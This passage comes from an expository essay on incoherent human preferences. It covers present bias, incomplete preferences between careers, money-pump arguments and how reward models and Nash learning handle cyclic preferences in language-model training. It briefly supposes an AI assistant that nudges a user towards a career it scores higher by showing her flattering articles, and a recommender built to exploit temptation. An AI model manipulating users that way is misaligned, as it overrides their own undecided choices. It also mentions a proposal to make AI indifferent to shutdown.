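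That is a substantial minority, but if most people are present-biased and know it, one might expect a larger share. Laibson (2018) calls this the commitment puzzle. Part of the answer may be that many people are naive. In his example, a naive smoker who has failed to quit for years still believes she will quit next week, so she sees no need to bind herself.

A calculation based on Laibson's model suggests another reason. Suppose an amount of effort e brings discomfort of e²/2 at once and a benefit of e later. A person planning ahead would choose an effort of 1, for a net gain of 0.5. When the time comes, a β of 0.8 reduces her effort to 0.8, but the net gain is still 0.48. Binding herself would therefore raise the gain by only about 4 per cent. Even a sophisticated person might refuse if there were a small chance that she would fall ill and need to get out of the commitment. Ericson and Laibson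 also point out that people can give priority to the present without wanting to commit themselves.

People who restrict their own choices may not be trying to be more patient. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of shoppers who repeatedly buy snacks in small, expensive packets. These shoppers may be trying to limit how much they eat, or they may wrongly expect each time that they will not want many. Kivetz and Simonson (2002), in *Self-Control for the Righteous*, describe people who commit themselves to indulgence. Someone who finds it hard to choose a cruise over saving for college may commit herself in advance to taking the cruise.

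More data would also not settle whether what customers want while planning should outweigh what they want when they go to withdraw the money. People have to commit themselves in advance, when they already prefer to wait, so opening an account is evidence only of what they wanted while planning.

### Learning what an impatient person wants

Software that recommends restaurants or articles has to interpret choices made under temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program to do this. It models many possible people, who differ in how much they value each option, how steeply they discount, what they believe, how randomly they act, and whether they are naive or sophisticated. It calculates how likely each of them would be to make the observed choices, and uses the results to update the probability that each matches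 the real person.

In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The usual method, which treats departures from the best choice as random noise, has trouble explaining her route, because she could have gone to a nearer doughnut shop. The new program can infer that she is naive, meaning that she preferred the café from a distance and did not foresee that the doughnuts would tempt her up close. Beth takes a longer route to the café, which suggests that she foresaw the temptation.

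Evans and colleagues then gave the program three trips by one person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and it gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion could easily have been evenly split. In another test, 120 people gave their highest ratings to explanations based on temptation, but they had already seen evidence that the person liked the café. When Evans and colleagues left that evidence out, explanations based on false beliefs or a simple preference for one of the doughnut shops did better.

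The program estimates how much Alice values each restaurant before discounting, which Evans and colleagues call her preference. A recommender that used this estimate would send her to the café. But the program also estimates her discounting, and a designer could use the same results to build a recommender that sends her to the doughnut shop when she is near it, or one that hides the shop from her map. The program infers why she acts as she does, but the designer still has to choose which of her selves to serve.

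Sometimes an observer cannot even tell from her behaviour what the patient self wants. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study programs that infer goals from behaviour. They prove that when people do not discount exponentially, their behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the best course of action. For example, suppose an observer knows that a woman's β is 0.8 and sees her choose a pleasure worth 100 now over some benefit tomorrow. She would make the same choice whether the benefit were worth 90 or 110, although without the present bias she should take the pleasure in the first case and wait in the second.

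### Platforms that learn from how long people stay

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, find the same problem in social media. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping someone will take them away. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from how it interprets their behaviour.

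In their model, each user has two systems. System 2 looks ahead, decides whether to visit the platform, and wants to see a limited number of items. System 1 reacts to each item as it appears. If system 1 likes the item, the user goes straight to the next one, whether or not system 2 wants to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave.

Suppose a user wants to see ten items on average. Each is worth 1.5 to her, and her time is worth 1 per item elsewhere, so without system 1 she would gain 5 from a visit. If half of the items appeal to system 1, she sees one unwanted item on average, so her visit lasts 11 items and her gain falls to 4. If the platform finds more gripping material and the share rises to 80 per cent, she sees four unwanted items, so the visit lasts 14 items and she gains only 1. At 85 per cent she would lose by visiting, so system 2 would make her delete her account,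 although the platform's figures would have improved until then.

Longer visits can also mean she is happier. If half of the items still appealed to system 1 but she wanted 13 of them instead of ten, her visit would again last 14 items, and she would gain 5.5. The platform cannot tell from the length of the visit which change it has made. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms collect information beyond engagement and use models of behaviour to work out what kind of content they have. They also warn against treating everything that appeals to system 1 as harmful.

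This analysis depends on counting only system 2's gains. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they take system 2's preferences as the user's "actual" preferences, so system 1's enjoyment adds nothing to her welfare. If it did count, and the four extra items amused her enough to make up for the time, the longer visit would have done her no harm.

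## Two careers that cannot be ranked

Preferences can also be incoherent because some of them are missing. Suppose a woman has job offers from a law firm and from an orchestra, as a clarinettist. She has thought about both for months, and neither seems better to her. Philosophers have discussed this pair of careers since Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Her preferences don't contradict each other, so there are none to discard. But they violate the completeness axiom, which requires her to prefer one option or be indifferent between them, so a system that needs a utility function for her has to fill in the missing preference.

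### The small-improvement argument

A simple test suggests that she isn't indifferent between law and music, though calling her indifferent would be the easiest way to fill the gap in her ranking. Suppose the law firm raises its offer by $1,000 a year. She prefers law with the raise to law without it, so if she had been indifferent between law and music, she would now prefer law with the raise to music. But she still prefers neither, because $1,000 is not enough to settle a choice like this.

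The argument relies on transitivity, which indifference can violate, as the coffee drinker in the earlier example showed. Like him, the woman might be overlooking small differences. A second raise helps test this. Suppose each raise is just large enough for her to care about. The original law job and the twice-raised one are then two noticeable steps apart, so music must be at least one step from one of them. If small differences were the only problem, she would prefer music to the original law job or the twice-raised law job to music. If she has neither preference, there is a real gap in her preferences.

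Leonard Savage, whose axiom Allais challenged, also had trouble telling indifference from a gap. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), he decided to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete by definition, because nobody strictly prefers each of two options to the other. But it replaces the gap in the woman's preferences with a violation of transitivity, which needs its own repair. Law with the raise is not preferred to music, and music is not preferred to law without the raise. Transitivity would then imply that law with the raise is not preferred to law without it, which is false.

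A choice need not express a preference, so people can have incomplete preferences even though, as defenders of completeness often say, they do choose in the end. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a traveler who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. The traveler may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking harder, and a record of the trip does not show which. If the woman joins the law firm, an AI that learns from her choices will probably record, perhaps wrongly, that she prefers law.

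### Six ways to finish the ranking

Suppose the orchestra could also offer a raise. There are now four options and six pairs. She has a preference in only two pairs, since she prefers each career with a raise to the same career without one. Six strict rankings of the four options fit these preferences.

| Ranking, best first | Neither raised | Only law raised | Only music raised | Both raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
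| Law+, law, music+, music | Law | Law | Law | Law |
| Law+, music+, law, music | Law | Law | Music | Law |
| Law+, music+, music, law | Music | Law | Music | Law |
| Music+, law+, law, music | Law | Law | Music | Music |
| Music+, law+, music, law | Music | Law | Music | Music |
| Music+, music, law+, law | Music | Music | Music | Music |

The plus sign marks a raise, and the last four columns show which career each ranking recommends. Each of the six rankings keeps both of her preferences and adds four that she never had, so looking for the smallest change does not help to choose among them. If ties are allowed, there are 13 possible rankings.

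Picking one of the six rankings at random isn't neutral either. If only law comes with a raise, five of the six rankings place it above music, so a random pick would send the woman to the law firm five times out of six, even though she has no preference between law with a raise and music.

She might finish the ranking herself. Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, model a person who gradually learns to rank more pairs without giving up any earlier preference. Under their axioms, she eventually settles on one of several possible complete rankings, so an AI that knows only her initial preferences cannot tell which one she will reach.

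### Four accounts of the gap

Philosophers disagree about why neither career seems better, and their accounts have different consequences for an AI that has to complete her ranking.

| Account | What is true of the two careers | What the AI does by ranking them |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | She has a ranking but does not know it | Guesses at a fact about her |
| Vagueness | It is neither clearly true nor clearly false that one is better | Draws a sharp line where she has a blurred one |
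| Incomparability | Neither is better, and they are not level | Invents a ranking |
| Parity | They are comparable, but in a fourth way | Replaces a true comparison with a false one |

Ignorance surely explains some cases. The woman may never have played in a professional orchestra, and a season as a substitute might show her that she hates touring. If the gap in her preferences closes as she learns more, whoever arranged the season has not chosen anything for her. Wang, who calls the ignorance account a minority view, argues that it cannot explain every case. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the student would still find the choice hard even if he could predict exactly what each option would achieve.

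In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Ruth Chang gives an example with lower stakes. Someone tastes a jasmine tea and a rooibos and finds neither tastier, and a slight improvement in one of them doesn't change her mind. It is hard to see what fact she is missing, though people can be unsure even about their own tastes.

John Broome treats such gaps as cases of vagueness. There may be no sharp point at which a rising salary makes law better than music, just as there is no sharp point at which a man losing his hair becomes bald. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), by Gustafsson, likewise distinguishes having no preference between law and the clarinet from having an indeterminate one.

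Chang objects that people may settle a vague case by stipulation, for example by tightening the definition of "bus". But nobody should decide where to place a foster child by choosing arbitrarily between two definitions of the child's best interests. This objection seems hasty, because the stakes may explain the difference. Wang, for example, sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona, although that choice can pass the same small-improvement test.

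Raz thinks the careers are incomparable, meaning that nothing about their value ranks them. Chang thinks that reason could not then guide the choice, yet people do choose careers for reasons. She proposes that two options are "on a par" when they are very different in kind but roughly as good as each other overall, with each better in some respects. On her view, a person can then commit to one of them, and the commitment itself gives her a reason she did not have before. An AI could not make this commitment for her, even if it predicted it perfectly, because the reason would not exist until she had committed.

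All four accounts fit the woman's behaviour, so an AI cannot learn which is right by watching her. It can start by assuming the problem is ignorance and help her find out more. If she still has no preference once she has learned what she can, the ignorance account becomes less likely. If one of the other three is right, she has no hidden ranking for the AI to discover.

### Many utility functions instead of one

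In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, someone with incomplete preferences still has a utility function that gives a higher number to any option she prefers to another. But we cannot work out her preferences from the numbers alone, because one option can have a higher number than another even when she does not rank the two.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided this loss in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. The person finds A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. If some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, she has a gap in her preferences and does not rank the two.

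Suppose the woman cares about pay and fulfilment, and both a 40 per cent and a 60 per cent weight on pay seem reasonable to her. Each weight gives one utility function.

| Career | Pay | Fulfilment | Utility with 40% on pay | Utility with 60% on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Law with raise | 8.5 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Music | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Music with raise | 4.5 | 8 | 6.6 | 5.9 |

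Both functions rank each career with a raise above the same career without one, but they disagree about every comparison between law and music. Mathematicians usually also include all the weights between 40 and 60 per cent. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leads to a convex set, one that contains every blend of its members. Adding the blends doesn't change the ranking here, because any comparison that holds at both 40 and 60 per cent also holds in between.

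Gambles raise a problem for this method. Suppose a teaching job scores 5.9 on both pay and fulfilment, so its utility is 5.9 under either function. The woman prefers neither law nor music to teaching, because each has a utility of only 5.6 under one of the functions. But a coin toss between law and music has an expected utility of 6.0 under both, so the method implies that she prefers the toss to teaching, even though she prefers neither of its possible outcomes to teaching.

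*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom to rule this out. Someone who prefers one gamble to another should prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. With enough different options, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this axiom and independence. The paper recommends giving up independence, which would require a different theory because sets of utility functions have independence built in.

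Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014) that standard decision theory offers no guidance for people with gaps in their preferences, although such people are very common. They want a new theory to satisfy a condition called Competitiveness, which permits an option if, however things turn out, its result is no worse than what the alternatives would have given.

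Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the law offer and which the music offer, and someone then adds a raise to the left-hand one. Under both of the woman's utility functions, the left-hand envelope is better by at least 0.2, so she should take it. But whichever offer each envelope contains, she prefers neither to the other, so Competitiveness allows her to take the right-hand one. It seems strange both to pass up a free chance of a raise and to insist on the left-hand envelope when she knows she would have no preference if she looked inside. A designer who represents her by a set of utility functions has already decided that she should take the left-hand one.

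### A money pump against gaps

*Money-Pump Arguments* argues that gaps are irrational because they can lead to a sure loss. Suppose the woman holds the law offer with the raise. A recruiter offers to swap it for music, and since she prefers neither, she may agree. The recruiter then offers to swap music for law without the raise, and she may agree again. If she does, she ends up with the job she started with at $1,000 a year less.

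This argument is weaker than the money pump against cycles, in which each swap gave the academic something they preferred. The woman's preferences allow both swaps but do not require either. Gustafsson thinks it is bad enough that they allow the loss. He also relies on principles of precaution, under which someone who foresees that she might make the losing swaps should pay to avoid them. Much depends on whether his argument for completeness works, because, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes, his arguments for the other axioms of expected utility theory assume completeness.

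In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that money pumps rest on an assumption that is probably false. He suggests that people with gaps in their preferences can protect themselves by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down. The woman may swap law with the raise for music, but she then refuses to swap music for law without the raise, because she has already given up law with the raise, which is better.

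Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this advice into a formal rule, building on one from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, a person discards every option she likes less than another, and then any option she finds exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds that she must not follow a plan if she earlier had a better one that was also acceptable. The woman can plan to keep law with the raise, to end with music, or to end with law without the raise. She discards the last plan and may follow either of the others.

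Petersen proves that this rule prevents sure losses for people who make a new plan at every step and for people who predict their own later choices. He gives no separate proof for people who stick to their first plan, because by definition they never carry out a plan that looked worse than another at the start. His proofs also cover uncertain outcomes, though for people who keep making new plans he assumes that the chance of an event does not depend on what they plan to do afterwards. Seamus Bradley likewise argues in *Pick the sugar* that someone who cannot compare a scuba holiday with a safari can still choose rationally over time.

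Gustafsson answers with decision-tree separability, the principle that what a person may rationally choose now should depend only on the options she can still reach. Suppose two women with the same preferences each hold the music offer and can swap it for law without the raise. One turned down law with the raise earlier, and the other was never offered it. Under Thornley's rule, the first may not swap but the second may. Gustafsson would say that neither woman can now get law with the raise, so the earlier offer should make no difference.

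This has some merit, since people often make bad decisions by dwelling on what they have already given up. But *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that separability ignores an agent's ability to remember how it got here. The objection seems stronger in this case, because the rule never makes the woman take something she likes less. It uses her memory only to choose between options her preferences already allow. Tan and colleagues likewise think the work by Thornley and Petersen counts against separability.

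But even if Gustafsson is right, his argument does not show which of the six rankings in the table she should adopt, because all six protect her from the recruiter. She would refuse to give up law with the raise under the first five, but would take music and keep it under the last.

The rule may also complete some of the woman's preferences. Once she has given up law with the raise for music, she refuses law without the raise, so she behaves as if she preferred music to law. In *Why Not Subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. Wentworth similarly objects in the discussion beneath Petersen's post that an agent that settles on a plan at the start and then follows it behaves as if its preferences were complete.

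Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. If unforeseen options keep appearing, Petersen's results limit how closely the agent's behaviour can come to resemble that of an agent with complete preferences. Petersen seems right about what the mule prefers, but Wentworth's point still matters to the woman. An assistant that followed the rule for her would keep turning down the plain law offer because of a swap she may have made on a whim.

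### Three proposals for AI

Thornley wants to make AI systems safer by building gaps into their preferences, so that they have no preference about when people shut them down. Other researchers want AI to respect the gaps in people's own preferences.

Tan and colleagues argue that representing a person's values with a utility function implies that she can always trade them off against one another. They mention someone choosing between a democracy where she would risk severe poverty and a richer country without political freedom. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each of her values, combines these evaluations as far as she can, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. A program could allow for this by giving each option several numbers, or a range, instead of a single score.

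They also see a danger in leaving the gaps out. An AI that regarded one career as best might manipulate people into it before they had formed a preference. If the woman's assistant gave law a slightly higher score, it would have a reason to show her more articles about happy lawyers. Tan and colleagues would rather align AI with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant. These standards could forbid the manipulation, but Wang points out that they can also conflict and create new hard choices.

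Chang proposes the Parity Framework, in which a machine can recommend either option, recommend a coin toss, or report that the choice is hard and return it to people. In her example, a hiring program finds two candidates on a par, one more productive and the other more creative. If the hiring committee commits itself to productivity, the program gives productivity just enough extra weight to put the first candidate ahead. The committee may instead "drift", choosing the first candidate without deciding that productivity matters more. The program then records the choice but keeps treating the two candidates as a hard case.

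This distinction would help the woman's assistant. If she commits herself to music, it can give music more weight when she later chooses where to live. If she drifts into law because the law firm called first, it should not conclude that she values money more than art. But it would have to rely on her account of whether she committed or drifted, and people often justify a choice after making it. Chang also accepts that returning hard choices to people may make AI too slow for some uses. She and her colleagues are still building the framework, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

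Wang argues that AI agents face two problems. The identification problem is that an agent designed to find the best option cannot recognise a gap. If it combines pay and fulfilment into one score, it always finds a winner or a tie. It could instead use Pareto optimisation, which lists every option that no other option beats or equals on all counts. Law and music would both be on the list, but so would a job that paid slightly more than law and made her miserable, even though she would easily rank that job below law.

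According to Wang, the identification problem leads to three failures of alignment.

- Blockage: designers cannot align an agent with values that have no exact exchange rate, because the agent needs one.
- Untrustworthiness: people have reason to distrust an agent that never finds any choice hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had decided without a struggle.
- Unreliability: an agent that learns from choices mistakes arbitrary picks for preferences.

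The concern about trust is the least convincing. People rely on route planners that never hesitate, and Wang accepts that people have long used ordinary algorithms without demanding the ability to hesitate. The concern about unreliability is more serious for the woman, because unreliability could distort everything her assistant later recommends.

Language models, however, can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that they are playing the part of a decision-maker, not weighing objectives of their own. That may be true, but it matters less for an assistant that only advises. If the assistant correctly tells the woman that her choice is hard and leaves it to her, she gets what she needs, whether or not the model itself finds anything hard.

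Wang suggests using an ensemble, a group of reward models that weight the same objectives slightly differently. If every model scores one option higher, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' rankings differ, it treats the choice as hard. The ensemble implements the set of utility functions in software. If one model gave pay a weight of 40 per cent and another gave it 60 per cent, the agent would treat the choice between law with the raise and music as hard.

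The range of weights determines which choices count as hard. If the designer had used 48 and 52 per cent instead, the models would still rank law and music differently at the original salaries. But with the same half-point raise for law, both would score law above music, by 6.16 to 6.08 and by 6.34 to 5.92. A designer who does not know the woman's own range has to choose one for her. Wang offers the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it.

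The resolution problem remains even if an agent recognises the gap. A person can settle a hard choice by rethinking what they want, but Wang argues that current AIs cannot revise their own objectives in this way, so they can only pass the choice to a human or pick arbitrarily. Wang is unsure whether anyone should build an AI that can do more, partly because it might adopt objectives that its users would reject. Even if an AI resolved the woman's choice by changing its own objectives, that would not give her a preference.

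### When nobody fills the gap

Leaving the two careers unranked respects the woman's preferences, but she still has to work somewhere. If the law firm wants an answer by Friday and her assistant is still waiting to hear from her, the offer lapses and she joins the orchestra. Waiting helps only if she can expect to learn something or make up her mind before the deadline.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule for such cases, which *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes as an inertia condition. A person keeps her default option unless she prefers an alternative. If she already works at the law firm, she stays there even when the orchestra offers a raise, and the same holds if she starts in the orchestra and the firm offers one. Two women with identical preferences would therefore spend their lives in different careers because of where they started. An assistant that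 followed this rule would add no preferences of its own, but whoever set the default would determine the choice.

Her choice can also depend on what else is on offer. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) models a person with gaps in her preferences who chooses an option only if she prefers nothing else on the list to it and prefers it to at least one other option there. If the list contains only law with the raise and music, neither qualifies, so she puts off the decision. A recruiter can then determine which career she chooses by adding an offer that she would never accept. If he adds law without the raise, she takes law with the raise, which she prefers to the new offer. If he instead adds a worse-paid place in the orchestra, she takes the original music job.

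## Training a language model on cyclic preferences

A language model has to respond to every prompt, so developers who train one on people's preferences cannot leave a cycle unresolved the way an assistant might leave two careers unranked. The standard method turns the cycle into a ranking. Since 2023, researchers have proposed alternatives that record the cycle unchanged and treat training as a game.

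### One score for each answer

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y has a score r(y), and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88 per cent. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

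Such scores always produce a ranking, so they cannot represent a cycle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that formulas of this kind impose transitivity on feedback that may not be transitive.

Suppose A, B and C in the earlier 80/65/60 example are three answers to the same prompt, and one woman makes all the comparisons, judging each pair equally often. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.47 for A, 0.14 for C and 0 for B.

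| Comparison | How often she chooses this way | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 62% |
| B over C | 65% | 47% |
| C over A | 60% | 42% |

The scores reverse two of her three preferences. But they match each answer's overall share of wins, so the ranking is A-C-B, the same as HodgeRank's. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the Bradley-Terry ranking always matches the Borda count's. The Borda count is a voting method that scores each option by how many others it beats on average.

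A model trained only to maximise the score would always answer A. In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight, τ, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its probability in the reference model multiplied by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's score. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the trained model answers A 96 per cent of the time. This approaches 100 per cent as τ shrinks towards zero.

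The result also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that if the data leave out one of the three pairs, they contain no cycle. Without the comparisons between A and C, a reward model ranks A first. Without those between A and B, it ranks B first, and without those between B and C, it ranks C first. Even when the data include every pair, C gets the highest score if the woman compares A with C more than 2.25 times as often as she compares each of the other pairs.

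### A game between two models

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can start by asking a language model which answer is better, then correct it with human comparisons. A preference model can represent the 80, 65 and 60 per cent preferences exactly. With enough data on every pair, its estimates also don't depend on which pairs come up more often.

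The developers still need a policy, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each answer. Munos and colleagues imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy, each policy produces an answer, and the preference model compares the two answers. Each player's payoff is the probability that her answer wins. The players are at a Nash equilibrium when neither can do better by changing only her own policy. Because the game treats the players alike, both can use the same policy at equilibrium, and each then wins half the time.

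In the example, each answer usually loses to one of the others, so the equilibrium is a mixed policy, which chooses among the answers at random with fixed probabilities. These probabilities, a, b and c, are the ones at which each answer would win exactly half the time against the mix.

- A wins 30 points more than half against B and 10 points less than half against C, so it breaks even when 0.30b = 0.10c.
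- B wins 15 points more than half against C and 30 points less than half against A, so it breaks even when 0.15c = 0.30a.

So c is three times b and twice a. Since the three add up to 1, the model should give A with probability 3/11, B with probability 2/11 and C with probability 6/11. The next table shows that nothing beats this mix.

| Rival answer | Against A (3/11) | Against B (2/11) | Against C (6/11) | Overall |
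|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Any mixture of the three answers also ties with the equilibrium, because its win rate is an average of theirs. The equilibrium therefore only ties with the reward model's policy of always giving A. Its advantage is that it wins at least half the time against any policy, whereas always giving A wins only 40 per cent of the time against C.

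C is now the most frequent answer, at 55 per cent, although A has the best overall record. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B so heavily that the mix needs a lot of C to stop A from winning.

Suppose the woman comes to like A even more, and chooses it over B 95 per cent of the time. The equilibrium probability of A then falls from 27 to 21 per cent, and that of C rises to 64 per cent. Kim and colleagues note that Nash learning can violate monotonicity, the principle that moving an answer up in people's rankings should never make it less likely.

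### The penalty can change the favourite

Munos and colleagues also penalize each player for diverging from the reference model. A player's payoff falls by τ times its own divergence and rises by τ times its opponent's. They prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who sometimes make errors.

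The penalty is useful because the preference model may be unreliable on answers unlike those in its training data, and because developers may want to keep the new model close to one they already know to be safe. But it also affects which answer the trained model gives most often. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium is 41 per cent A, 19 per cent B and 40 per cent C. If τ is 0.05 and the woman's preferences are unchanged, it is 37 per cent A, 16 per cent B and 47 per cent C.

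Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD to find the equilibrium. At each step, the current model writes one answer, and an opponent that blends the current model with the reference model writes another. The preference model estimates the probability that the first answer is preferred, and this estimate is the reward for the next update. Munos and colleagues prove that the model approaches the equilibrium in a simplified setting where developers can adjust each answer's probability separately, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all the model's past versions, which would take a lot of memory to store for a large language model.

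### Cycles from disagreement

It is uncertain how often developers face such cycles. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) study cycles in a group's majority preferences, known as Condorcet cycles. They prove that, if there are no exact ties, a reward model can give the higher score to the answer most people prefer in every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The reward model need not use the Bradley-Terry formula. They also show that any cycle of more than three answers contains a cycle of three.

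To estimate how common cycles are, Liu and colleagues assume that everyone has a strict ranking of all the answers. They randomly drew the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6 per cent of the resulting groups had a cycle. They also prove that, with three or more people, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. This holds if people pick rankings completely at random, and also if some answers are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

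These estimates, including the 6 per cent, are for imaginary groups and were not measured from real training data. Real people agree about a great deal, such as that a relevant answer is better than gibberish, and this makes cycles less likely. But a language model can produce a vast number of answers to most prompts, including many of similar quality, and the proof makes it plausible that cycles exist somewhere among them.

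A cycle also matters less if people prefer some other answer to every answer in it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a majority of 51 to 53 per cent prefers a fourth answer to each of them. Nash learning without a penalty then always gives the fourth answer. Liu and colleagues prove that it uses a mixed policy only when no answer beats all the others. Under their assumptions, the lack of such an answer also becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, though more slowly. With three people, the chance that one answer beats all the others roughly halves each time the number of answers quadruples.

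A reward model can go against the majority even without a cycle. Suppose two people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and three others rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three to two, so Nash learning gives C. The reward model's Bradley-Terry scores put A first, because all five people prefer it to B. Liu and colleagues count this against reward models, but A is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last, while two people rank C last.

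### What an equilibrium means for one person

The usual defence of a mixed policy is that it gives different groups their turn. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. Together these preferences form a cycle. If one type makes up 32.3 per cent of the population and the others 33.8 per cent each, a reward model leads to a policy that always gives the same answer. A tiny shift in the population can switch that policy to a different answer. The equilibrium gives the three answers 33.8, 33.8 and 32.3 per cent of the time, and such a shift changes these percentages only slightly.

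This defence has limits even for groups. Kim and colleagues consider a case with two answers, where slightly more than half the people prefer one of them. Without a penalty, Nash learning always gives that answer, just as a reward model does. Nash learning gives minorities a share of the answers only when there is no overall winner.

The defence of a mixed policy is even weaker for one person, because there are no groups to share the answers among. Liu and colleagues assume that individuals don't have cyclic preferences, and say that such cycles would make it "impossible to align with a single individual, let alone a group". Their theorem doesn't need this assumption, because it uses only the percentages for each pair, which could come from one person's repeated choices.

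The woman's percentages could not even come from a group of people who each have consistent preferences. Since 60 per cent of choices favour C over A, at most 40 per cent of the group could rank A first. By the same reasoning, at most 20 per cent could rank B first and at most 35 per cent could rank C first. That leaves at least 5 per cent with no first choice, but everyone with consistent preferences would have one.

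If she has a stable cycle, no other policy would win more than half of her comparisons with the equilibrium policy. That may be good enough for everyday requests, where variety does little harm, but it is less attractive when the choice matters. The academic with three contracts has three firm preferences, so every margin in her cycle is equal and the equilibrium gives each contract a one-third chance. Whichever contract she drew, she would prefer one of the others, and nothing in her preferences suggests that she wanted to choose at random.

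### Other solutions for the same numbers

Stackelberg learning, the method that Pásztor and colleagues propose, takes its name from an economic model in which one firm moves before another. A Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The Leader therefore chooses the answer that wins most often against its strongest rival. In the example, A wins 40 per cent of the time against its strongest rival, compared with 35 per cent for C and 20 per cent for B, so the Leader always gives A and the Follower replies with C.

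If the woman keeps asking for improvements, the Follower replaces C with B, and then B with A. She is then back where she started, even though she preferred each new answer to the last. The same thing happened to the academic after the dean's three swaps, but the woman has lost only time. This method does not remove the cycle, so the answer she ends up with depends on when she stops asking.

Going round the cycle is useful in the case Pásztor and colleagues have in mind, where the cycle comes from disagreement between users who each have a clear favourite. Suppose a third of users rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Three independent draws from the Nash mix include a user's favourite 70 per cent of the time, while the Leader's answer and two replies from the Follower always include it. A person whose own preferences are cyclic has no favourite for the Follower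 to find.

In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), Koriyama and Liang replace the game with a random process that moves from answer to answer. The chance of moving to an answer is proportional to its probability in the reference model times e^U, where U measures how much people prefer that answer to the current one. The final policy gives each answer as often as the process visits it in the long run.

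Koriyama and Liang discuss two ways to calculate U from the percentages. One takes the logarithm of the odds, so that 80 per cent counts as the logarithm of 4. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, the woman gets A 40 per cent of the time with this method, B 26 per cent and C 34 per cent. The other method subtracts one half from each percentage, which gives 35, 32 and 33 per cent for A, B and C.

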